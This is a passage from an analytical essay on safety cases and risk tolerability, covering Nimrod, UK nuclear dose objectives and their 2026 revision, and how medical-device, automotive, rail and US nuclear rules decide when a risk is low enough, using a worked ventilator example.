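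The Nimrod example gives each side some support. Leveson recommends searching for ways a system could cause harm, and this had happened to some extent, since H73 was on the list. The worst errors came later, when people who wanted a finished safety case had to deal with the open entries, which is roughly what one would expect from her objection. The example also shows that a claim of safety is dangerous when nobody has the job of challenging it, or when the person with that job does not do it. It does not show whether a competent challenger would have overcome the bias, because the project team and QinetiQ both failed to read the reports properly.

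### The "risk case"

In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases", to remind people that they were managing risk and should not assume safety. Each type of aircraft would have one risk case for its whole life, supported by a single register of risks. The services or the regulator would write it instead of paying a contractor to do so, and the people who flew and maintained the aircraft would be heavily involved. He wanted the documents to be short, easy to understand and in proportion to the risk.

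In his December 2009 statement *Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave (2009) welcomed the Ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. He did not name the four it had refused, so it is unclear whether the new name he had recommended for safety cases was among them or failed to catch on. The Military Aviation Authority, which the Ministry set up in response to the review, still calls the document an "Air System Safety Case".

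Haddon-Cave had also proposed that the regulator should own each risk case. The Ministry instead gives the safety case to the duty holder and keeps the regulator separate. This is probably an improvement, because a regulator that owned the case would have had little incentive to challenge it.

Changing how people worked proved harder. The Military Aviation Authority reports that its audits found that safety cases were poorly understood, especially while the Ministry was buying new aircraft and bringing them into service. Teams responsible for equipment often led the work, and many safety cases still lacked a connecting argument. The Authority commissioned research into the problem, and the results came in 2016, seven years after the review.

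Renaming the safety case a "risk case" might have helped slightly, because an author completing it for a hazard with no classification would at least be thinking about risk. But the most damaging word in the Nimrod's safety case was "Tolerable", which already describes a risk. The Ministry's own project team chose that word after the contractor had left the entry open, so neither the new name nor writing the document in-house would necessarily have prevented the error.

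### How high the risk is, and how sure anyone is

When the project team classified H73 as "Tolerable", it gave a level of risk to a hazard that nobody had properly assessed. The earlier classifications, "Open" and "Unclassified", were poor results, but a careful reader could at least see from them that the risk was unknown. "Tolerable" suggested that somebody had assessed the hazard and found the risk acceptable.

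The level of a risk and the confidence in its estimate call for different responses. If good evidence shows that a risk is high, the company has to change the plant or the work. If a risk looks low but the evidence is weak, the company may need to test its assumptions and restrict the work until it has done so. The Military Aviation Authority separates the two in its five-part model of a safety case, where "Hazards Managed" is one part and "Confidence" in the safety case is another.

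Doubt about an argument can matter more than the figure the argument produces. Suppose the cold store's engineers calculate that the fitter's yearly risk of death from an ammonia leak is 1 in 100,000. The calculation relies on the gas detectors working. If they have drifted out of adjustment, the true risk is 1 in 500. The risk that the company should assume is then

(chance the argument is sound × 1 in 100,000) + (chance it is not × 1 in 500)

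If the engineers are 99 per cent sure of the detectors, this comes to about 1 in 33,000, and two-thirds of it is due to the 1 per cent chance that they are wrong. At 80 per cent it is about 1 in 2,500, and at 50 per cent about 1 in 1,000, which is the limit for all of a worker's risks together. In each case the engineers could write that they calculate the risk at 1 in 100,000 and judge it tolerable and ALARP. A reader could not tell from that sentence whether the engineers had ever tested the detectors.

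Engineers can rarely give a reliable percentage for the chance that their own argument is right, so the sum is more useful as a warning than as a method. It suggests that once a calculated risk is very low, the company will usually gain more by checking the assumptions than by refining the figure. In this example, testing the detectors might cost a few hundred pounds.

The belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" had the same weakness. If a fleet has the same chance of a particular kind of accident every year, thirty years without one rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a chance higher than about 1 in 10 a year. The relevant record was also shorter, because the permanent refuelling equipment dated only from about 1989. The 16 years from then until work on the safety case ended rule out only a chance higher than about 1 in 6 a year. Even that overstates what the record shows, because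 the aircraft were ageing and flying harder, and there had been warnings. In November 2004, while the safety case was still in progress, a hot air duct ruptured on another Nimrod.

Careful wording can hide this kind of doubt. Haddon-Cave repeats an example from Kelly, a box in a diagram that reads "All identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated", with a reference to the hazard log. The log may contain strong evidence for some hazards, an engineer's guess for others and a note about further work for the rest. Because one claim covers them all, a manager who reads only the diagram will trust the mitigation of each hazard equally.

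Sujan describes the aim of a safety case as a system that people can regard "with confidence as acceptably safe", which mentions both confidence and safety without separating them. The cold store's engineers could separate them by writing that they calculate the risk at 1 in 100,000 a year, that nobody has tested the detectors since 2023, and that the risk could be as high as 1 in 500 if the detectors have drifted. They could add that they will test the detectors this week and that no fitter will enter the plant room without a portable alarm until then.

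## How nuclear benchmarks came to be read as targets

For each of nine kinds of radiation risk, ONR gives its inspectors two figures to compare the calculated risk with. The higher is the Basic Safety Level and the lower is the Basic Safety Objective. ONR bases them on the two boundaries of HSE's tolerable region and publishes them in its *Safety Assessment Principles*, the guidance that inspectors use to judge a safety case. Some of the figures are radiation doses, and others are risks of death or accident frequencies.

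The UK Government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, led by the economist John Fingleton, explains how ONR uses the benchmarks. A new plant should at least meet every Basic Safety Level. Two of these levels are also legal limits on a person's yearly dose: 20 millisieverts (mSv) for a worker and 1 mSv for a member of the public. A plant that misses one of the other levels may keep running only if nothing more is reasonably practicable in the short term and the operator has a clear plan to reduce the risk. ONR will also consider shutting the plant down.

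Once a plant meets the Basic Safety Objective, ONR thinks that further scrutiny would be a poor use of its inspectors' time. The operator must still reduce the risk further if that is reasonably practicable. An operator may also stop short of the objective if going further is not reasonably practicable.

### Where 0.02 mSv comes from

The objective that critics attack most concerns the dose that someone outside the site receives while the plant is running normally. ONR derived it from two assumptions. One is HSE's figure of 1 in a million a year for a broadly acceptable risk of death, which HSE chose because it adds so little to the ordinary risks of life. The other is the linear no-threshold model, the international standard in radiation protection. It assumes that any dose, however small, carries some risk of fatal cancer, and that the risk rises in proportion to the dose. A dose of 1 sievert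 (1,000 mSv) adds 5 per cent to a person's chance of eventually dying of cancer. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the objective:

0.000001 a year ÷ 0.05 per sievert = 0.00002 sieverts a year = 0.02 mSv a year

Under the same model, the legal limits correspond to a yearly risk of 1 in 20,000 for the public and 1 in 1,000 for workers. The second figure is also HSE's upper limit for workers.

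The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 mSv a year, nearly all of it from natural sources and medical procedures. In Cornwall, where the ground gives off more radon gas, the average is 8.3 mSv. A transatlantic flight adds about 0.08 mSv, four times the yearly objective of 0.02 mSv. The Review concludes that this objective is far too cautious.

These comparisons show how small the dose is, but they do not refute the derivation. On the linear model, 2.7 mSv a year carries a risk of about 1 in 7,400, and having to live with natural radiation does not mean people have agreed to let a company add to it. Anyone who thinks 0.02 mSv is too low has to reject the model at low doses, HSE's 1 in a million, or the decision to combine them. The taskforce objected mainly to combining them. It noted that even the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), which supports the model,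 admits that the effects of low doses are uncertain.

Another of its comparisons is weaker. The ICRP recommends planning for a public dose of no more than 0.3 mSv a year from any one source, and Canadian and Japanese operators typically plan for 0.1 to 0.3 mSv. But those figures are ceilings, and operators are supposed to go below them where they reasonably can. The British objective is the level below which the regulator stops asking for further reductions, so it ought to be lower. The comparison is fair only if British operators treat the objective as a design requirement, as the taskforce says they do.

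### Two ways to misread an objective

Suppose a nuclear waste store gives each of 100 neighbours a dose of 0.05 mSv a year and will operate for 40 years. A £5 million filter would reduce the dose to the objective of 0.02 mSv a year. On the linear model, the filter would prevent 0.006 deaths, a benefit of £12,000 at £2 million per death. The filter costs more than 400 times the benefit, so the operator may refuse it. If no cheaper measure is available, the risk is ALARP at two and a half times the objective, but an operator who reads the objective as a target would still buy the filter.

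At a second store the dose is already down to 0.015 mSv, and a £200 shield would reduce it to 0.005 mSv. The shield would prevent 0.002 deaths, worth £4,000, so the law requires it. An operator who reads the objective as a target has already met it and leaves the shield out. (The ICRP cautions against adding up very small doses to predict deaths, so both sums give only a rough idea of scale.)

Fingleton's taskforce found the first mistake among operators and regulators, who had come to stress "as low as" and neglect "reasonably practicable". The second mistake appears in Hazards Forum's *Risk, regulation and innovation*, which refers to a threshold below which a risk is "intrinsically ALARP" and suggests that one line of justification should then be enough. Present law contains no such threshold, though one line may well be enough for a tiny risk.

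ONR's wording contributed to the first mistake. ONR lists the figures as "numerical targets", calls the lower ones "objectives", and says in its guidance that they reflect modern standards and expectations. A designer could easily conclude that a modern plant is expected to meet them. In 2006 the nuclear inspectorate, then part of HSE, also lowered the dose objectives because average doses in the industry had fallen, although ONR acknowledges that estimates of the risk had not changed significantly. The Review describes the result as a ratchet, because an industry that does better than its objective may then be given a stricter one.

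Operators had their own reasons to accept this. They expected adding another safety measure to take less effort than persuading ONR it was unnecessary. Some lacked the experienced staff to make the argument, and newcomers feared for their reputation with the regulator. Much of the industry is close to a monopoly, so it has little financial reason to resist.

A number also offers certainty. Stephenson Harwood's *Too Close To Home* (2026) discusses another ONR benchmark, a formula for how many people may live near a new reactor. Government policy applies it as a pass-or-fail test. The law firm criticises the test but concedes that with fixed benchmarks "developers know where they stand". "Reasonably practicable" doesn't give them that certainty, so a developer with a tight schedule will be tempted to use an available number instead.

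### Good practice and the 30-centimetre lift

The taskforce found a similar change in how relevant good practice is read. ONR's guides describe good practice to give inspectors a starting point for an assessment, but designers often treat the descriptions as requirements, and some call them "regulatory good practice". The newest plant can then become the standard for the next one, whether or not the risk has increased.

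Its main example is the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor (ABWR), which Hitachi-GE submitted to ONR's Generic Design Assessment, a review of a reactor design before anyone applies to build it on a particular site. The spent fuel pool was on the operating deck, as is standard in boiling water reactors. Hitachi-GE argued that this arrangement was ALARP, citing experience from other countries.

Some ONR inspectors disagreed, citing the 30 cm limit on lifts at Sizewell B as relevant good practice. Sizewell B is a different type of reactor with a fundamentally different layout. The alternatives discussed included two lifting systems, ramps and a major redesign of the building. One ramp would have needed a structure 230 metres long, in effect requiring a redesign of the whole site. According to the Review, these options were grossly disproportionate and some would have increased the risk. ONR eventually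 accepted the original design, after the dispute had taken considerable time and money.

If this account is right, the inspectors overlooked the word "relevant", since a lift limit from one layout is of little use in judging another. But the taskforce left out the supporting evidence for its case studies so that people would speak openly. It also does not explain what accident the inspectors were worried about, or how much the delay cost. The inspectors may have had a better argument than the one the taskforce attributes to them.

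In another ABWR example, the designers added high-efficiency filters to the ventilation of two areas. The taskforce says this expensive change cut the dose by one ten-thousandth of the legal limit. If that means the public limit, the filters cut the dose by 0.0001 mSv a year and the yearly risk by 5 in a billion. The taskforce cites this as an example of operators and designers adding controls to satisfy the regulator when they could have defended the controls they already had.

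Those who do defend their position sometimes succeed. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, argued for less demanding earthquake protection at a new facility and saved about £94 million and nine months.

### ONR's answer

ONR's *Response to the Nuclear Task Force Interim Report* (2025) calls the tolerability framework "still relevant and useful in guiding regulatory attention". Defenders of the objectives likewise say that the figures help inspectors decide when to stop and do not bind operators. ONR conceded that the framework had not always worked as intended, partly because operators were reluctant to push back. It said they seldom challenged its decisions, although it publishes procedures for doing so, and seldom sent it a quantitative cost-benefit analysis.

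ONR also gives an example of restraint. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, an international programme of tests found that reactors like Sizewell B should have filtered ventilation added to the containment building, to reduce the public's exposure in an accident. ONR writes that it agreed with the operator, EDF, that this work, which would have cost about £40 million, was "not necessary or proportionate", but then explains that EDF will install the equipment before the plant runs beyond its original lifetime. So ONR let EDF postpone the expense, which is reasonable but shows less restraint than the first statement suggests.

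In *Nuclear regulations in transition*, Peter Bishop (2025), who has assessed nuclear control systems for decades, thinks the taskforce's interim report made some valid points. He agrees that operators are reluctant to push back, and says he has never seen one do so. But he has seen ONR's principles prevent a bad design, in which a less important system could change the behaviour of a more important one. He says deciding what is proportionate "is not an easy job", and suggests that operators and regulators agree ground rules away from the pressure of a live project.

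ONR is right about what its guidance says, and the law supports it, but this is only a partial defence because ONR itself chose the words "target" and "objective". An independent study of ONR's culture, which ONR commissioned in 2023, also found a tendency towards perfectionism and risk aversion. The taskforce did not blame only ONR. A witness told UK Parliament that the taskforce had identified "a systems problem".

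### What the taskforce wanted to change

The Review's first proposal was that ministers should define tolerable risk for the nuclear sector, because this is a judgement about how society values the benefits and risks of nuclear power. An ALARP assessment does not explicitly count the wider benefits of the electricity. The Review estimates that one reactor at Hinkley Point C could avoid 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year by replacing gas. A minister can take that into account when setting the boundaries of tolerable risk, but an inspector cannot when deciding about a filter.

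Ministers would then direct ONR to treat risks at or below the broadly acceptable level as ALARP unless there were "strong and compelling reasons to the contrary". The taskforce had considered going further and creating a "safe harbour", a fixed level at which a risk would automatically count as ALARP. Under the presumption, ONR could still ask for the £200 shield if it had a strong enough reason, whereas a safe harbour would prevent anyone from insisting on it. Because the direction would be addressed to the regulator, the operator's duty under the 1974 Act would presumably remain, so a court could still ask why the shield was missing.

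The taskforce also wanted regulations to replace gross disproportion with proportionality. It cited Lord Mance's remark in Mrs Baker's case and noted that international radiation protection does not use the stricter test. An employer would consider the nature and likelihood of the hazard, how much harm it could do and to how many people, and the cost, time and difficulty of the measure. The employer would also consider official guidance and whether the measure might prevent "a desirable activity". This last factor would be a real departure, because the loss to everyone else if a power station is never built does not currently count against a measure.

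How much the new test would change in practice depends on what "proportionate" means, because the list of factors does not specify how far the cost of a measure may exceed its benefit. If it means that the cost may not exceed the benefit at all, the disproportion factor becomes 1 at every level of risk, and the cold store's operator could decline to install the £400,000 isolation system. If it means only that the margin should grow with the risk, the test is close to what the taskforce says already happens, with a factor of 1 at the Basic Safety Objective and 10 at the Basic Safety Level.

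### Caution as a baseline

The fullest objections have come from barristers. 39 Essex Chambers' *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026) accepts that the present system causes delay and uncertainty, but argues that proportionality in nuclear regulation has traditionally operated within a highly precautionary framework. It adds that if ministers describe caution as inefficiency, they change the baseline for judging what is proportionate, and so may change how regulators carry out their legal duties. The article also raises the question of how far ministers can lawfully steer a regulator that Parliament made independent, and suggests that opponents may test this in court.

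The taskforce's best examples of excessive caution concern doses in normal running, which an operator can measure and which are far below what people receive from natural rock and medical procedures. Reducing them further at great expense protects hardly anyone. For rare accidents, nobody can check the estimate against experience. ONR makes this point about foreign reactors. Those at Fukushima had run for many years between them, but that did not show how they would withstand an earthquake and tsunami of a kind that comes once in several thousand years. The taskforce conceded that some of ONR's figures reflect hazards of this sort, but still wanted a review of all nine.

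39 Essex Chambers also mentions environmental groups' hostile reaction, but that was to separate proposals to relax the rules protecting wildlife habitats. Trade unions have an interest in the legal test because it determines what their members' employers may refuse to pay for. The government has promised to consult the unions before changing the test.

### Ministers take up the definition

The government had been working on the problem before the taskforce finished. In November 2025 it published an overarching principle and nine supporting ones, agreed with regulators and the industry. ONR welcomed them the following February in *Government, regulators and industry unite on new efficient regulatory principles* (2026). Most of them concern conduct, such as talking early and making clear who decides what. In *Ways of Working* (2025), the UK government also states that reducing a risk so far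 as is reasonably practicable is not the same as minimising it "at any cost", and asks regulators to distinguish legal requirements from guidance. If a risk would be hard to measure, or to tell apart from everyday risks, that should help people decide when "enough evidence is enough".

The document states that it introduces no new requirements, so it restates existing law for people who had stopped applying it. It also warns that safety margins accumulate when analysts add one cautious assumption to another. The calculated risk may then be far higher than the real one, and the operator may spend money reducing a risk that exists mainly in the calculation.

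In March 2026 the UK government responded to the taskforce and supported all 47 of its recommendations. The government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) promised a panel of independent experts to examine how the nuclear sector applies the tolerability framework and to define the framework's terms for the sector. The panel would also consider whether ministers should direct ONR to presume that broadly acceptable risks are ALARP, a proposal the government had not yet adopted. The government ruled out changes to HSE's framework, the linear model and the legal dose limits.

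The response criticises the 0.02 mSv figure for leading regulators to impose upgrades "where there are no health benefits". This is hard to reconcile with keeping the linear model, under which every reduction in dose has some benefit. The government could have made its case by saying the benefits are too small to justify the cost.

It is also unclear whether the gross disproportion test will survive. In the main text of its response, the government promises to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, which suggests that the term will stay. But in an annex it promises to clarify "the legal definition of proportionality", having regard to the taskforce's suggestions, which were to abolish the test. The government's summary of the present law also reverses the test, saying that employers must act provided the benefit is not grossly disproportionate to the cost. Read literally, this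 would excuse an employer from the precautions that offer the most safety for the money. It is probably a drafting slip.

The government intended to consult on the definition by summer 2026 and settle any changes by the end of the year, without reducing the protection of workers or the public. It also plans to let ONR consider economic growth, climate and national security in its decisions. The Chancellor wrote to the industry and its regulators to ask how each organisation intended to increase its appetite for risk within the law. In August, 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (2026) predicted that risks which might now stop a licence application "may, in future, be seen as acceptable", although it thought that nothing ONR had done so far amounted to a radical reset.

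### The new name and the new numbers

ONR had begun revising its *Safety Assessment Principles* by September 2025, before the taskforce published its final report. In the draft that ONR (2026) released for consultation on 27 July, the numerical targets become "risk indicators", the Basic Safety Objectives become "Regulatory Focus Levels", and four of the values rise.

| Who receives the dose, and when | 2014 objective (mSv) | 2026 draft focus level (mSv) | Increase |
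|---|---|---|---|
| Employee who does not work with radiation, in a year of normal running | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 times |
| Person off the site, in a year of normal running | 0.02 | 0.1 | 5 times |
| Person on the site, in a fault | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 times |
| Person off the site, in a fault | 0.01 | 0.1 | 10 times |

The new name makes it clearer whom the figures are for. ONR says that they "are not targets for dutyholders", who may choose other measures for their own plants. A designer can no longer cite the word "objective" as a reason for buying the £5 million filter. But the old guidance also said that the figures did not mark the point where operators could stop reducing risk, and many ignored it. An operator without the expertise to argue from first principles will still want a number, and the focus level will be the most readily available.

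The draft also gives inspectors a firmer instruction. Under the earlier wording, further scrutiny below the objective was a poor use of their time, but the draft says they "should not seek additional safety improvements" once a plant meets the focus level. A few sentences later, ONR writes that it "would not normally" pay attention to such risks, which leaves room for exceptions. An inspector who notices that the £200 shield is missing might reasonably be unsure which sentence to follow.

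Changing the numbers would have affected inspections even if ONR had kept the old name. The neighbours of the first waste store receive 0.05 mSv a year. This is above the old objective, so an inspector could ask what more the operator could do. It is below the new focus level, so the inspector would normally leave the store alone. The law still requires the operator to adopt any cheap measure that would reduce the dose, but perhaps only the operator will now look for one.

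On the model that produced the original figure, the new off-site dose corresponds to a higher risk:

0.0001 sieverts a year × 0.05 per sievert = 0.000005 a year, or 5 in a million

This is five times the level at which HSE's broadly acceptable region begins, so a risk between 1 and 5 in a million is in the tolerable region. The government has left both the framework and the linear model in place, and together they still give 0.02 mSv. ONR instead reached 0.1 mSv by considering potential doses around nuclear sites, existing and modern designs, and how accurately such doses can be measured in practice.

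Those are sensible reasons for deciding where to send inspectors. A regulator gains little by pursuing doses it can barely measure, and 5 in a million is a twentieth of HSE's upper limit for the public. But they don't show that society regards the risk as broadly acceptable. ONR partly blurs this distinction by describing the focus levels as "a level of risk so low" that it would not normally devote attention to them, which is almost how HSE describes the broadly acceptable region. It would be clearer to say that ONR has decided to stop looking at some risks that HSE classes as tolerable.

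The sum above does not work for the fault figures, because the risk from a fault also depends on how often it occurs. ONR gives no separate reason for their tenfold increase off the site, the largest in the table, although the case for caution is strongest for faults. The list of changes leaves out the objective of 1 mSv a year for employees who work with radiation, which the taskforce had also criticised.

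ONR may still change the figures. The expert panel was due to report by June, but at the end of July ONR was still waiting for its findings and intended to update the risk framework once it had them. The consultation closed on 18 September, and ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) gives December as the expected date of the final version. If the panel keeps 1 in a million as the boundary of broadly acceptable risk, ONR will have to explain why its inspectors stop at a risk five times as high.

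## Other formulas for the same judgement

Outside British safety law, people use other wording to conclude that they may stop reducing a risk. European law requires makers of medical devices to reduce risks "as far as possible". Car engineers claim the "absence of unreasonable risk", some European railways show that a new system is at least as safe as an existing one, and the American nuclear regulator looks for "reasonable assurance of adequate protection". Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, draw on several older industries and add two more criteria: use of the best available technology, and the consent of the people affected. They observe that each type of criterion may reflect an ethical viewpoint, which people rarely make explicit.

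The formulas are easiest to compare when applied to a single device. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Medical Devices — Guidance on the Application of ISO 14971* (2023), a reprint of an international guide, gives the example of a ventilator that pumps air into a patient's airway at too high a pressure. The possible remedies are a blower too weak to reach that pressure, an over-pressure valve, and an instruction to use only the manufacturer's hose.

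Suppose a company sells a home ventilator for £10,000. Some patients need a strong blower, so the company relies on the valve. If an electronic component fails while the valve is stuck, the pressure can kill the patient. For someone who uses the ventilator day and night, the chance of this is 1 in 200,000 a year. A second, independent valve would remove almost all of that risk without affecting the treatment, but it would add £2,500 to the price. (In the guide's example the cause is a software failure. The guide counts software failures among the events whose probability is hard to estimate, and tells manufacturers who cannot estimate a probability to judge the risk by its severity alone.)

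Over ten years of use, the second valve would prevent 0.00005 deaths per ventilator, a benefit worth £100 at £2 million per death. The valve costs 25 times that. Under ALARP, the company could decline to fit it even at a disproportion factor of 10, unless good practice already required two valves.

### The dispute over "as far as possible"

A European directive of 1993 required manufacturers to eliminate or reduce the risks of medical devices "as far as possible". Manufacturers commonly followed ISO 14971, the international standard for managing these risks. The European Union had "harmonised" the standard, which meant that manufacturers who followed it could presume they complied with the parts of the law it covered.

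The 2007 edition let each manufacturer decide what level of risk was acceptable, and an annex described the ALARP approach. In October 2010 a broad majority voted to keep the standard as it was. A month later the European Commission formally objected to it and to several other harmonised standards. The Notified Bodies Recommendation Group's *Consensus Paper for the Interpretation and Application of Annexes Z* (2014) recounts these events. Notified bodies check medical devices before manufacturers may sell them in the EU.

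The objection led to a new European edition, *Medical devices* (2012), from CEN, the European standards committee. CEN left the requirements unchanged but added annexes listing seven "content deviations", points on which the standard fell short of the law or might seem to. The third concerned ALARP. According to the annexes, the directive required manufacturers to reduce risks "without there being room for economic considerations", so manufacturers and notified bodies could not apply any part of ALARP that took account of cost.

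Other deviations removed other reasons for a manufacturer to stop reducing risk. It could not disregard negligible risks, or set its own threshold of acceptable risk before it had reduced all risks. It had to use safe design, protective devices and safety information together, and could stop adding types of control only when another would not improve safety. It could not count information given to users as reducing risk, and it had to weigh the risks against the medical benefit in every case.

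Read literally, these annexes oblige the ventilator company to fit the second valve and then consider a third. The third would help only if the other two failed, but that is still an improvement. The annexes applied only in Europe, so the same device could fall short of the standard there and satisfy it everywhere else.

The notified bodies and the manufacturers' associations answered in October 2014, complaining that a strict reading gave manufacturers no point at which to stop reducing risk and could deprive patients of affordable devices. They also had a good legal argument from a recital (an introductory paragraph) of the 1993 directive, which stated that "reducing" risk must be interpreted with regard to "technical and economical considerations compatible with a high level of protection". This is hard to reconcile with an absolute ban on considering cost, although in EU law a recital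 guides the interpretation of a requirement and cannot override it.

The Notified Bodies Recommendation Group proposed several points at which a manufacturer could stop reducing risk. The manufacturer could rely on the controls in a recognised standard, preferably a harmonised one. If no such standard existed, it could use historical data, best medical practice and the state of the art. It could also stop when further measures would not improve safety. The group still held that a manufacturer must not trade safety against "business perspectives".

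The weak step in this proposal is the assumption that "risk" in the directive means "unacceptable risk" in the standard. That turns a duty to reduce every risk as far as possible into a duty to reduce only the unacceptable ones, which the 2012 annexes had ruled out. The manufacturers in the group also had an interest in the outcome. The group's paper carries a notice that the Commission had not accepted it.

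Some manufacturers may have moved the discussion of cost elsewhere. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, quote trade advice that the economic impact of risk should go in "a separate document". The quotation doesn't show how many companies followed this advice. An advantage of ALARP is that it puts the argument about cost in the safety case, where an inspector can challenge it.

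### What manufacturers must do now

Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), which replaced the directive, reducing risks as far as possible means reducing them "as far as possible without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio". The manufacturer must also ensure that the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk are acceptable when weighed against the benefits to the patient.

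ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), the next edition of the standard, requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify levels. ALARP remains in it. StarFish Medical's *ALARP to AFAP, the MDR and ISO 14971:2019+A11:2021* quotes a note that lists ALARP as one permitted approach, alongside the wording of the EU definition. Manufacturers in the EU cannot choose freely between them, however. BSI, the British standards body, told them in a question-and-answer document, *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices* (2019), that the old directives and the new regulations all require risk to be reduced as far as possible.

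CEN dropped the list of deviations from the European version. In December 2021 it instead added a condition that a manufacturer's criteria for acceptable risk must comply with the regulation. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/1182* (2021) has listed the amended standard as harmonised since May 2022. But following the standard does not prove that a manufacturer has reduced a risk as far as possible. According to BSI's *European standard for risk management of medical devices is amended*, for some requirements the standard covers only the process, not how the manufacturer carries it out for a particular device.

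The new definition now lets a manufacturer refuse a safety measure that would spoil the treatment. The international guide gives the example of an electrosurgical unit, which becomes safer at lower power but stops working below a certain level. Similarly, too many alarms can confuse a device's user.

Cost is harder to account for, because the definition does not refer to it. The second valve reduces the ventilator's risk and leaves its benefit unchanged, so the benefit-risk ratio improves and, on the wording alone, the company must fit the valve whatever the cost.

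The company could reply that the higher price would leave some patients without a ventilator. Under the Bureau of Indian Standards' guide, cost counts to the extent that it affects people's health, for instance if a measure would make a device too expensive and therefore unavailable. Suppose a health service with £1 million can buy 100 ventilators with one valve or 80 with two. The extra valves would prevent 0.004 deaths over ten years, but 20 patients would have no ventilator. The company's argument is strong if the budget is fixed. It fails if the health service can find the extra money or the company can absorb the cost, because then nobody goes without. The guide also warns manufacturers not to use economic practicability to justify unnecessary risk, and not to weigh residual risk against a business advantage.

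The regulation also tells manufacturers to take account of the state of the art, and a recital to the companion regulation on diagnostic tests connects this directly to the duty to reduce risks as far as possible. Fraser and Bello y Villarino report that assessors now accept state-of-the-art measures as evidence that a manufacturer has met that duty. If the current standard for home ventilators requires one valve and competitors fit one, a notified body would probably accept one. The state of the art then serves much the same purpose as relevant good practice in Britain. Fraser and Bello y Villarino find the term vague to the point of being circular, since it is unclear whether standards should follow the state of the art or determine it.

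A manufacturer is not allowed to reject a measure merely because it costs too much, but in practice it can often stop reducing risk once it matches the standards and its competitors. The rules may change again, as the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) aims to simplify the device regulations and reduce their burden.

### "Unreasonable risk" in road vehicles

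ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, defines safety as the "absence of unreasonable risk". A risk is unreasonable if people judge it unacceptable in a certain context according to "valid societal moral concepts". Such concepts are as hard to measure as the willingness of "society as a whole" in HSE's definition of a tolerable risk.

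The standard therefore has engineers rate each hazard by how severe the injury could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the fault would matter, and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. A table converts the ratings into one of four safety integrity levels, from A to D, or into a finding that ordinary quality management is enough. Level D is for faults that could kill in common situations where hardly anyone could prevent the accident. The level determines how rigorously engineers must design and test the system. The vehicle maker and its suppliers make these judgements, and people with a specified degree of independence review the most important work.

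The ventilator's fault would rate level D, since it can kill, the patient is always exposed, and a sleeping patient can do nothing about it. For random hardware failures at this level, the standard suggests a target of less than 1 in 100 million per hour of operation. (Koessler and colleagues give a stricter limit for American aviation, 1 in a billion per flight hour for failures that would prevent safe flight and landing.) The ventilator's figure of 1 in 200,000 a year is about 1 in 1.75 billion per hour. If the company has also met the other level D requirements, such as checks that would reveal a stuck valve, it may leave out the second valve without comparing the valve's cost with its benefit.

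### Comparison with existing risks in European rail

EN 50126, the European standard for the reliability and safety of railways, describes several principles for accepting risk. One is ALARP, which it associates with Britain. Another is the French principle *globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good", which requires the overall risk of a new transport system to be no higher than that of an equivalent existing system.

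With this test, engineers don't have to ask how much risk society will tolerate, because people already travel on the existing system. Its weakness is that the result depends on which system they choose for comparison. If the ventilator company's previous model had one valve and was otherwise no safer, the new model passes. If a competitor sells an equivalent ventilator with two valves and a lower overall risk, the new model may fail. Even then the company need not fit the second valve, because "overall" allows it to make up the difference elsewhere, perhaps with a more reliable battery. A wholly new technology may have no equivalent system to compare it with.

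The German principle, minimum endogenous mortality, compares the new system with the background risk of death. It starts from the age group least likely to die, children between 5 and 15, and puts their yearly risk of death from technical causes, such as transport and machinery, at 2 in 10,000. A new system must not add significantly to this. Since a person may be exposed to many technical systems, engineers usually allow each of them a twentieth of the total:

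0.0002 a year ÷ 20 = 0.00001 a year = 1 in 100,000 a year

The valve fault uses half of this allowance, so the ventilator passes with one valve if all its other faults together use no more than the other half. But the figure of 2 in 10,000 is old, and children of that age in much of Europe now have a lower risk of death from all causes combined. If engineers recalculated the allowance from current death rates, the ventilator might need the second valve.

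The choice of principle depends on national law and on the railway. Under an EU regulation of 2013, a company that proposes a significant change to the railway can follow a recognised code of practice, compare the change with a similar system or estimate the risk explicitly. An independent body then assesses its work.

### "Adequate protection" in American nuclear regulation

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires nuclear plants to provide "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) grants a licence if it has "reasonable assurance" of this. "Adequate protection" is the level of safety required, and "reasonable assurance" is how confident the NRC must be that the plant achieves it. British safety cases often don't state how much confidence is required, and the Nimrod's didn't.

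The NRC generally presumes that a plant provides adequate protection if it complies with NRC regulations. Koessler and colleagues note that American nuclear regulators use risk thresholds to help determine adequate safety measures, but no law defines adequate protection by the NRC's numerical safety goals or any other number.

In *Union of Concerned Scientists v NRC* (1987), a federal appeals court held that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires, but may do so when it requires more than adequate protection. The following year, the NRC rewrote its rule on changes to existing plants. Operators must make any change necessary for adequate protection, regardless of cost. For other changes, with some exceptions, the NRC must show that they would substantially increase protection and that the increase justifies the cost.

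Suppose a regulator with the same powers has already approved the ventilator. If it decides that one valve does not give adequate protection, the company must fit the second. Otherwise the regulator could not require the second valve, because it would have to justify spending £2,500 for a benefit of £100. Even a £500 valve would probably fail this test, although ALARP would require it at a disproportion factor of 10. The burden of proof is also the reverse of Britain's, because the NRC has to justify requiring anything beyond adequate protection.

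### The answers compared

| Formula | Source text | Test | Who decides | Must the company fit the second valve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
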